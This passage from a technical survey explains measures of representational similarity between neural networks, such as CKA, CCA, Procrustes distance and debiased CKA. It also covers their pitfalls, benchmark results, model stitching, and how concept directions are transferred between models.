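describe the zebra in sun, the zebra in shade, the horse in sun and the horse in shade, in that order. Then *a* records stripes and *b* records sunlight. The first network has two neurons, *X* = [*a*, *b*], and the second has one, *Y* = [*a*]. Their similarity tables are

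| | *K*: zebra, sun | zebra, shade | horse, sun | horse, shade | *L*: zebra, sun | zebra, shade | horse, sun | horse, shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, sun | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Zebra, shade | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Horse, sun | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, shade | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying matching entries of *K* and *L* and adding the results gives 16. The squared entries of *K* add up to 32 and those of *L* to 16, so CKA is 16/(√32 × √16) ≈ 0.71. The shorter route gives the same answer, because *Y*ᵀ*X* is (4, 0), whose squared norm is 16, while ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ is √(4² + 4²) = √32 and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ is 4.

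Now suppose that the first network represents sunlight three times as strongly, so that *X* = [*a*, 3*b*]. This is the centered layer from the first table in this reference, with its columns swapped. *Y*ᵀ*X* is still (4, 0), but ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ rises to √(4² + 36²) = 36.2, and CKA falls to 0.11. If the network instead represents stripes three times as strongly, so that *X* = [3*a*, *b*], CKA is 0.99.

| Measure | *X* = [*a*, *b*] | *X* = [*a*, 3*b*] | *X* = [3*a*, *b*] |
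|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Share of the variance of *X* explained by *Y* | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes distance, both matrices scaled to norm 1 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.32 |

The canonical correlation is 1 each time, because the first network always contains an exact copy of the second network's only feature. A linear probe could also read stripes perfectly from all three versions of *X*. A CKA score of 0.11 therefore means that what the networks have in common accounts for little of the variance in one of them, and it isn't evidence that they lack a common concept.

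Kornblith and colleagues make the role of variance explicit by rewriting both measures in terms of principal components. Let *u*ᵢ contain the inputs' scores along the *i*th principal component of *X*, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to the variance that this component explains. Let *v*ⱼ and μⱼ be the same for *Y*. Then

mean squared CCA = (1/*p*) Σᵢⱼ (*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)²,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

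Both add up the squared overlaps between components, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the two components' variances. In the example, sunlight in [*a*, 3*b*] has nine times the variance of stripes, so CKA is 1/√(1² + 9²) = 0.11. The Procrustes distance depends less on variance because it uses the sum of the singular values of *Y*ᵀ*X*, while the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, which gives large values more influence.

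Kornblith and colleagues also show that a regularized form of CCA varies continuously between CCA and CKA. It replaces the weight λᵢ with λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). When κ is zero, every component has the same weight, which gives mean squared CCA up to a constant factor. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to variance and the result approaches CKA.

Whether variance should count depends on the question. The factor of 3 may be only a convention, since the next layer could undo it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can be exactly aligned, in what it calls the weak sense, without having a high CKA score, because scaling or duplicating features changes how much they count. CCA or linear regression is better for testing whether one network's features can be read linearly from another's, provided there are many more inputs than dimensions. CKA is better for comparing the most prominent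 structure in each network.

### The layer-matching test

To test the measures on a case with a known answer, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy. With a good measure, this should be the layer in the same position. They repeated the test on ten English-to-German translation Transformers with 12 sublayers each, recording activations at four points within each sublayer. For the Transformers, the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across these points.

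| Measure | Image classifiers (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA without normalization | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
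| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the image classifiers, random guessing would be right about one time in ten, and most of the CCA measures did little better. CKA was almost always right. Without the normalization, its accuracy fell to 22.2 per cent, presumably because layers with large activations got high scores regardless of what they represented.

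CKA's advantage largely disappears on the Transformers, where PWCCA and plain CCA often beat linear CKA. All layers of these Transformers have the same width, and the researchers compared them on 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has dimensions. Both conditions favour CCA, so its failure on the image classifiers does not mean it fails everywhere. But CCA does not detect a regular difference in how the Transformers' attention and feed-forward sublayers scale their features, because it ignores the scale of each direction.

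The test also relies on the assumption that layers in the same position should be the most similar, which is plausible for networks with the same design. It checks only the ranking of scores, so it does not establish what a score of 0.8 means. The test did not include RSA or the Procrustes distance.

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to look for faults in a network's design. They made an image classifier deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent, but the deepest version, with eight times as many repeated layers, reached only 91.3 per cent. CKA showed that more than half of that network's layers were very similar to its last layer. Consistent with this, the accuracy of linear probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA also indicated that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100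 classes, had similar early layers. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so the shared design alone did not explain why the early layers were similar.

### Wide and deep networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, applied CKA to ResNets with up to 224 layers and up to ten times the standard width. Computing CKA for such networks on a whole dataset takes a lot of memory, so they computed the numerator and the two parts of the denominator on batches of 256 images and averaged each across batches before dividing. Because the ordinary formula is biased in small samples, they used a corrected estimate whose expected value does not depend on the batch size.

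For each network, they drew a heat map of the similarity between every pair of layers. In small networks it looked like a checkerboard, because activations just after a residual connection, where a block's output is added to its input, resembled each other more than they resembled activations inside the blocks. In very wide or very deep networks, a large bright square appeared, usually in the later layers. They named this square the *block structure*. It means that many consecutive layers have nearly the same activations according to CKA.

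The block structure depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When the researchers kept the design fixed and reduced the number of training images, the block appeared in narrower networks too. Inside the block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance and hardly changed from layer to layer. When one component dominates both layers, the formula for CKA reduces to approximately

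CKA ≈ (*u*₁ · *v*₁)²,

the squared cosine between the two first components. Removing the first component from the activations nearly eliminated the block.

Other evidence suggested that these layers did little. Linear probe accuracy rose steadily through networks without a block but hardly improved inside a block. Deleting parts of the block from the middle stage of a network, while keeping the residual connections, had little effect on test accuracy. Each layer still applied a non-linear function to its input rather than simply copying it.

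Wide and deep networks without a block had similar activations at the same proportional depth, such as halfway through. In networks with a block, the layers inside it had highly similar activations, but these activations differed greatly between networks, even between two of the same design trained from different random initial weights.

Wide and deep networks also differed in their outputs. The researchers trained 100 copies of a deep ResNet and 100 of a wide one, with nearly the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two groups made different mistakes on individual images, and they differed much more than two groups of the same design did. On ImageNet, wide networks were more accurate on buildings and landscapes (74.9 against 74.6 per cent) and deep ones on consumer goods (72.4 against 72.1). These gaps are statistically significant but very small.

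Two years later, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same researchers (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the block to a small group of test images that produced activations far larger than the rest, all pointing in similar directions. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white ones in another, which explains why blocks differ between networks. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly. When the researchers left out the 10 per cent of images with the largest scores on the first component, the block vanished in all three networks they examined, and leaving out 1 per cent was enough in one of them. A high CKA score can therefore depend on a small part of the data, which is one of several reasons to interpret such scores cautiously.

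### Following a layer through training

The same measures can compare a layer with itself at different points in training. Using SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input reached their final form first, and they saved computation by freezing early layers during training. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) used linear CKA to compare representations at many pairs of moments in training runs of up to 4,000 passes through the data. They studied a ResNet and a vision transformer, which is a transformer applied to images.

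In the vision transformer, the layers changed together, often abruptly, when the network went from learning general patterns to memorizing unusual or mislabelled images, and again when it began training further after fitting every example. The ResNet's layers did not change together, so the order in which layers settle depends on the type of network.

### The measures side by side

The table assumes centered activations. It leaves out scores that compare only each input's nearest neighbours, though these scores matter when studying whether different models converge.

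| Measure | What it ignores | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Rotation and overall scale | The pattern of distances between inputs, to which high-variance directions contribute most |
| CCA | Every invertible linear map | All directions equally, including those with almost no variance |
| SVCCA | Rotation and overall scale; other linear maps only if the same components pass the threshold | All directions that pass the variance threshold, equally |
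| PWCCA | Overall scale, but not every rotation | Shared directions that resemble many neurons of one chosen network |
| Linear regression of *X* on *Y* | Every invertible linear map of *Y*; rotation and overall scale of *X* | High-variance directions of *X* |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation; overall scale if both matrices first get the same norm | Matched directions, in proportion to their standard deviations in the two networks |
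| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale | Matched directions, in proportion to their variances, so that a few can dominate |
| RBF CKA | Rotation; overall scale if σ is a fixed share of the median distance | Nearby inputs when σ is small, broader structure when it is large |

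## What a similarity score does and does not show

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that the similarity measures CKA and CCA measure how well linear probes trained on two networks agree, averaged over random targets.

### From probes to CKA

Let *z* be a list of target values, one for each of the *n* inputs, such as +1 for zebras and −1 for horses. Ridge regression fits a linear readout *Xw* to *z* by minimizing ‖*z* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖², which gives

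*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*z*.

If the penalty λ is very large, *X*ᵀ*X* hardly matters next to λ*I*, so *w* is approximately *X*ᵀ*z*/λ. With *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, the predictions from the two networks are then

*Xw* ≈ *Kz*/λ and *Yv* ≈ *Lz*/λ.

The dot product of these predictions, *z*ᵀ*KLz*/λ², measures how well they agree. Now choose the target at random, so that its entries are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. The average of *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ is then 1 when *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise, so the average of *z*ᵀ*KLz* is tr(*KL*). Dividing by the corresponding averages for each network paired with itself cancels λ:

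tr(*KL*) / √[tr(*K*²) tr(*L*²)] = CKA(*X*, *Y*).

With no penalty, the predictions are *P*_X*z* and *P*_Y*z*, where *P*_X = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ and *P*_Y is the corresponding matrix for *Y*. The average dot product of the two predictions is tr(*P*_X*P*_Y), which equals Σρᵢ², the sum of the squared canonical correlations. If both layers have *p* dimensions, normalizing divides this sum by *p* and gives the mean squared correlation.

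For yes-or-no concepts, these readouts are two of the probes described earlier. *X*ᵀ*z* points along the difference of class means, so CKA compares difference-of-means probes. The readout without a penalty points along the covariance-corrected difference, so CCA compares probes with that correction.

Harvey and colleagues derive both measures from a general penalty, *w*ᵀ(*aC* + *bI*)*w*, where *C* is the covariance of the activations. Setting *a* to 0 gives CKA, setting *b* to 0 gives CCA, and other choices give measures in between. They also show that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalized activations is small, the average gap between readouts must be small too. But the average gap can be small while the Procrustes distance is large if the difference between the two similarity tables is spread over many dimensions.

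### An average over all targets

High average similarity between two networks does not guarantee that a particular concept can be read equally well from both. In the earlier example with four photographs, the first network represented stripes three times as strongly as sunlight, and the second represented only stripes. CKA was 0.99, but a probe for sunlight would have an AUROC of 1 on the first network and 0.5 on the second.

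The average also includes many targets that nobody would call concepts. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign yes-or-no labels to 1,000 photographs, and nearly all of them look random. Real concepts tend to give similar photographs the same label, which violates the assumption that the entries of *z* are uncorrelated. One can average over more realistic targets by replacing tr(*KL*) with tr(*KK*_z*L*), where *K*_z contains the average of *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ for each pair of inputs.

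Harvey and colleagues also calculate the best and worst cases. Among targets of length 1, the highest and lowest values of *z*ᵀ*KLz* are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(*KL* + *LK*). In the example where CKA was 0.99, the largest is 144, for stripes, and the smallest is 0, for sunlight. Someone interested in a single concept can compare *Kz* with *Lz* for that concept's labels instead of using the average.

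### Comparing scores with what networks can do

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argue that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes. They removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to read sentiment from the rest. For each measure, they recorded the point at which the distance from the original activations exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random weights.

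| Measure | Components removed by then | Probe accuracy (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before the change in CKA stood out. This happens because, when a layer is compared with a reduced version of itself, CKA weights each component in proportion to the square of its variance. A component with a tenth of the largest one's standard deviation therefore counts only a ten-thousandth as much.

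PWCCA did best here but failed another test. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did not have this problem.

For a more quantitative test, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference. They then calculated the rank correlation between how far each of the other representations was from the reference and how much less accurate it was.

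| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's random seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT's random seed and number of components removed | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
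| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs about numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image classifier's seed | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

In the last four rows, accuracy was measured on different inputs from those used to calculate the distances. The third row shows that activations on ordinary sentences can help predict which models will fail on misleading ones. But in most layers, no measure did better than chance on the questions about numbers. One possible reason is that the models' accuracy varied less on these questions than on the misleading sentences, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent.

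### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended such tests to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, texts and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the six tests compare similarity scores with differences in the models' outputs. Three check whether models trained in the same way score as more alike than models trained differently. The training differed in the share of random labels, the reliability of an artificial clue to the label, or the amount of data augmentation (artificial changes to the training inputs). The last checks whether similarity falls as two layers of a network get further apart.

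The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for the image classifier ResNet-18. Jaccard similarity compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, dividing the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The first two rows and the last give rank correlations, and the others give areas under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means the scores separate the groups perfectly.

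| Test | CKA, BERT | CKA, ResNet | Procrustes, BERT | Procrustes, ResNet | Jaccard, BERT | Jaccard, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clue | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
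| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

No measure was best throughout. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language, Jaccard similarity for images, and neighbour-based measures for graphs. Preprocessing also changed the scores. In the random-label test on BERT, the Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the researchers first scaled each matrix to norm 1, and 0.86 when they did not.

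The ground truth in these tests is partly an assumption, because models trained differently may still learn similar activations. The benchmark also covers only the last hidden layer, except in the test of distance between layers.

### Changing a score without changing the output

In these benchmarks, the differences between networks came mainly from training. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, instead altered activations directly. They made a copy of an activation matrix, left a subset *S* of the inputs in place, and moved all the others a distance *c* in one direction. If *S* contains a share ρ of the inputs, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

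[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [‖μ_S‖² / mean ‖*x*‖²] × √*R*

as *c* grows. Here μ_S is the average centered activation in *S*, and *R* = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. *R* is known as the *participation ratio* and measures the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and *d* if all *d* components have equal variance.

*S* can be a single input, because moving all the others away from it has the same effect on CKA as moving it away from them. With 10,000 inputs, an *R* of 100 and an input of typical length, the limit is about 0.001. Moving that input by 100 times the typical length of an activation lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.1, even though the other 9,999 activations are unchanged.

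If the weights of the next layer are perpendicular to the direction of movement, that layer computes exactly what it did before, and the network's output does not change. Davari and colleagues also prove that one can move two classes apart without changing the boundary between them or its margins, so a linear classifier works equally well before and after the move. They developed an optimization procedure that makes CKA much higher or lower with little effect on a network's behaviour.

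Outliers can also raise a score. If the same input produces a very large activation in two otherwise unrelated networks, CKA approaches 1, because that input accounts for nearly all the variance in both. The block structure described in the previous section also arose from a few images with very large activations. So the problem occurs in ordinary networks, although the deliberate manipulations do not show how often.

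Like outliers, duplicated features can lower CKA, and *Contravariance Theory* proves that they can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if one network represents 100 uncorrelated features equally strongly, and a second represents the same features but has 1,000 copies of one of them, CKA is about 0.11, although a linear probe can read every feature perfectly from both.

Irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit of roughly √(*k*/*n*) for CKA, measured on *n* inputs, between *k*-dimensional activations and a copy with strong noise in many additional dimensions. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can also be low when two networks rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, if one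 network stretches large distances more than small ones.

### Why unrelated activations can look alike

Two layers of unrelated random numbers can have a CKA close to 1 if there are too few inputs, because the diagonal of each layer's similarity table compares each input with itself. If a layer has *P* independent random numbers with variance 1 for each of *n* inputs, each diagonal entry is about *P*, while the other entries are typically about √*P* in size. The squared diagonal entries add up to about *nP*², and the other squared entries to about *n*²*P*. If *P* is much larger than *n*, the first sum is much larger, so both tables are close to multiples of the identity matrix and their CKA is close to 1.

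Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices with *P* and *Q* columns, which one can write as

CKA ≈ 1 / √{[1 + (*n* + 1)/*P*] [1 + (*n* + 1)/*Q*]}.

For 1,000 inputs and two layers of equal width, it gives these values:

| Width of both layers | CKA of random activations |
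|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 |

Real activations usually vary along fewer effective dimensions than random numbers do, which reduces the bias. But the bias can still create false trends in comparisons of layers with different widths.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing two image classifiers with recordings of people's brains as they viewed photographs. They shuffled the brain responses so that these no longer matched the photographs. For functional MRI, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher in the correct order than in the shuffled one. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields around the head, the order made no difference.

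*Debiased CKA* removes the comparisons of inputs with themselves. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and then replaces every other entry *K*ᵢⱼ by

*K̃*ᵢⱼ = *K*ᵢⱼ − *r*ᵢ/(*n* − 2) − *r*ⱼ/(*n* − 2) + *t*/[(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)],

where *r*ᵢ is the sum of row *i* and *t* is the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal. After the same correction to *L*, the score is the cosine between the two tables. Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their paper, and Nguyen and colleagues used the same correction when they computed CKA in batches.

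In the brain study, debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data. It was slightly positive for functional MRI data in the correct order and showed no similarity for MEG data. Only the debiased version reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers of image classifiers and later areas resemble later layers.

Unlike ordinary CKA, the debiased score can be negative. In the example with four photographs, the score for [*a*, *b*] and [*a*] falls from 0.71 to 0.50, and the score for stripes alone and sunlight alone falls from 0 to −0.50. With four inputs, two unrelated features have an average squared correlation of 1/3 by chance, so an ordinary score of 0 is below the average for unrelated features.

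The correction is not perfect. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an exactly unbiased estimator. Brain recordings have a second source of bias, because they sample only some of the neurons and the calculation also compares each neuron with itself. The squared distance between the centered tables, each divided by its number of neurons, does have an unbiased estimator, so the paper studies that distance. Unlike CKA, it depends on the overall scale of the activations.

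The variance of their estimate is at most a constant times

*D*²ε + ε², with ε = 1/*n* + 1/*N*_X + 1/*N*_Y,

where *D* is the true distance and *N*_X and *N*_Y are the numbers of sampled neurons. This rate does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs have. The formula can guide the design of an experiment. With 1,000 images and 50 neurons from each brain, ε is 0.041. Doubling the number of images lowers it only to 0.0405, while doubling the number of neurons lowers it to 0.021.

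### How to report a similarity score

The following procedure combines these findings.

1. Describe the comparison: the networks, layers and tokens, the number and source of the inputs, the width of each layer, the preprocessing and the exact formula. For ImageNet classifiers, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000.

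2. Calculate a null baseline by shuffling the rows of *Y* many times and recomputing the score. This preserves the structure of each network's activations but breaks the match between inputs. If 4 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A significant result shows only that the two matrices are related, and even untrained networks may pass because both respond to the same pixels. Scores for untrained networks, and for two copies of one network trained from different random weights, provide more informative comparisons.

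3. Use measures that treat variance differently, such as debiased CKA, the Procrustes distance and CCA or linear regression, testing the last two on new inputs.

4. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling the inputs, and also the neurons if the recordings include only some of them. Xiong and colleagues warn that this is unreliable when their distance is close to zero, where a permutation test is one alternative. Then remove the 1 per cent of inputs with the largest activations and recompute the score to see whether a few inputs determine it.

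5. Check what the networks can do. If the claim concerns a concept, train the same kind of probe for it on both networks and compare their accuracy on new inputs. If the claim concerns behaviour, compare the outputs, including on unusual inputs. Another option is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared it with CKA on images constructed to produce nearly the same activations in the first network as real photographs do, and the two methods could disagree considerably.

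## Translating activations and concept directions between networks

If two networks represent inputs in similar ways, a simple map should turn one network's activations into ones the other can use. Researchers test this by joining parts of two networks, or by finding a concept direction in one and using it in the other. These tests measure whether the second network still works, which a similarity score cannot do.

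### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, another image classifier. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the method into a general way to compare networks:

1. Train two networks, *A* and *B*, and freeze their weights.
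2. Take the first *l* layers of *B* and the layers of *A* that follow its own layer *l*.
3. Put a small trainable map *s* between them.
4. Train only *s*, using the labelled training data for *A*'s task.
5. Measure the error on test data and subtract the error of the original *A*.

The result is the *stitching penalty*. If *A* misclassifies 5 per cent of test images and the stitched network misclassifies 7 per cent, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means that *A*'s later layers classify more accurately with *B*'s early layers than with *A*'s own.

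For image networks, *s* is usually a one-by-one convolution, which multiplies the channels in every grid cell by the same matrix and so cannot move information from one cell to another. With 256 channels on each side, the matrix has 65,536 weights. The map has to be simple for the same reason a probe does. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers.

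By contrast, for pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 points at any layer. The early layers of ImageNet networks that had learned their features without labels could replace those of an ordinary classifier with a penalty of up to 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. This may be because the map can discard irrelevant dimensions that lower CKA.

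Stitching can also show which of two representations is better, whereas CKA gives the same score in both directions. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when it received early layers trained on 25,000. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. Even early layers from networks trained only to distinguish animals from objects worked well in a ten-class classifier.

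*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Bansal and colleagues took low penalties as evidence that the networks had essentially equivalent representations. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that stitching can succeed even when the representations are not equivalent. They used images of handwritten digits with a different background colour for each digit, so a network could classify them by colour or by shape. A network trained to use colour could supply the early layers for one trained to use shape, with no loss of accuracy at any layer they tested.

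The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the map on colour patches alone. The stitched network classified every patch correctly, while the digit network was 99 per cent accurate on its own task.

A little algebra explains how this can happen. Suppose that the first network's activations form tight clusters around the points *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, one for each class. Let *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ be activations that the second network assigns to its own *k* classes. If the cluster centres are linearly independent, there is always a matrix *M* such that

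*Mc*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ for every *i*,

whichever way we pair the classes. The labels tell the training procedure which pairing to produce, so the map can connect red patches with the digit 0.

Smith and colleagues then replaced the first network with random vectors scattered around a random centre for each class. They also joined networks trained on different kinds of data. The table gives the percentage accuracy for ResNet-50 networks. "Stylized" images have altered textures, so a network must rely more on shape.

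| Early layers from | Later layers from | Joined before block 1 | Joined before block 3 | Joined before the final classifier | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet | Stylized images | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized images | ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

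Stitching succeeded more often in later layers, where classes tend to form separate clusters. When the researchers scattered the random vectors more widely, accuracy fell, as the clustering explanation predicts. The experiments with birdsong and random vectors departed from the usual procedure, because the researchers trained the map on a different task from the second network's. The first experiment with coloured digits followed the usual procedure, so the objection also applies to ordinary stitching.

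A failed stitch is ambiguous too. The representations may be incompatible, or training may simply not have found a good map.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a stricter test. Starting from noise, it constructs images that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones. It then trains the map on these images and tests it on real ones. If the second network relies on a cue that the first doesn't use, the constructed images may lack that cue, and a map trained on them to reproduce the second network's responses will then work badly on real images. Under this test, networks that used different cues no longer looked alike. Networks trained to withstand *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to cause mistakes, also looked less similar to ordinary networks than in earlier stitching results.

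Another response is to choose a task that requires more than keeping classes separate. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, stitched together networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. They tested whether the stitched networks could still plan successfully, and found limited losses in performance for several pairs. However, they used small multilayer perceptrons as maps, which can do more of the computation themselves than linear maps can.

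### Relative representations

Stitching requires training a new map for each pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues avoided this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) by describing each input through its similarities to a fixed set of *anchor* inputs. If the anchors have activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, the relative representation of an input with activation *x* is

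*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₖ)).

The table shows an input and three anchors in an imaginary network, in a copy whose activations are rotated by 90 degrees, and in a copy whose first coordinate is doubled.

| | Original | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 3 | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (6, 4) |
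| Input | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (8, 3) |
| Relative representation | (0.80, 0.60, 0.96) | (0.80, 0.60, 0.96) | (0.94, 0.35, 0.97) |

The original and the rotated copy give the input different coordinates but the same relative representation, because rotations preserve angles. A classifier trained on relative representations from the first network would therefore work on those from the second without further training. Moschella and colleagues also applied the idea to *autoencoders*, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. They combined the encoder of one autoencoder with the decoder of another trained from different random weights.

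The stretched copy gets a different description, so the method depends on the networks differing by little more than a rotation and a change of overall scale. A shared offset also changes the cosines, as in the zebra and horse example in the first section. The choice of anchors limits what the description can contain. For example, three anchors reduce a 4,096-dimensional activation to three numbers. Cosines also discard the activation's length.

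### Two rules for carrying a direction

To carry a concept direction from model *A* to model *B*, one first runs the same texts through both and records an activation for each text. The texts need no labels and need not concern the concept. Ridge regression then fits a map that predicts *B*'s activations from *A*'s:

*h*_B ≈ *Mh*_A + *b*.

Suppose that adding a vector δ to *A*'s activations makes its output more positive. Researchers call such an intervention *steering* and δ a *steering vector*. The corresponding change in *B* is

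[*M*(*h*_A + δ) + *b*] − [*Mh*_A + *b*] = *M*δ.

The constant *b* cancels, so the steering vector becomes *M*δ.

A probe needs a different rule, because it has to give *B*'s activations the same scores that it gave *A*'s. We therefore need a map in the opposite direction, *h*_A ≈ *Nh*_B + *c*. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

*w* · *h*_A ≈ *w* · (*Nh*_B + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*) · *h*_B + *w* · *c*.

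The probe's direction in *B* is therefore *N*ᵀ*w*, and the last term only shifts the threshold. If *N* is the inverse of *M*, the direction is (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. The two rules give the same result when *M* is a rotation, because (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ then equals *M*, but they generally differ for other maps.

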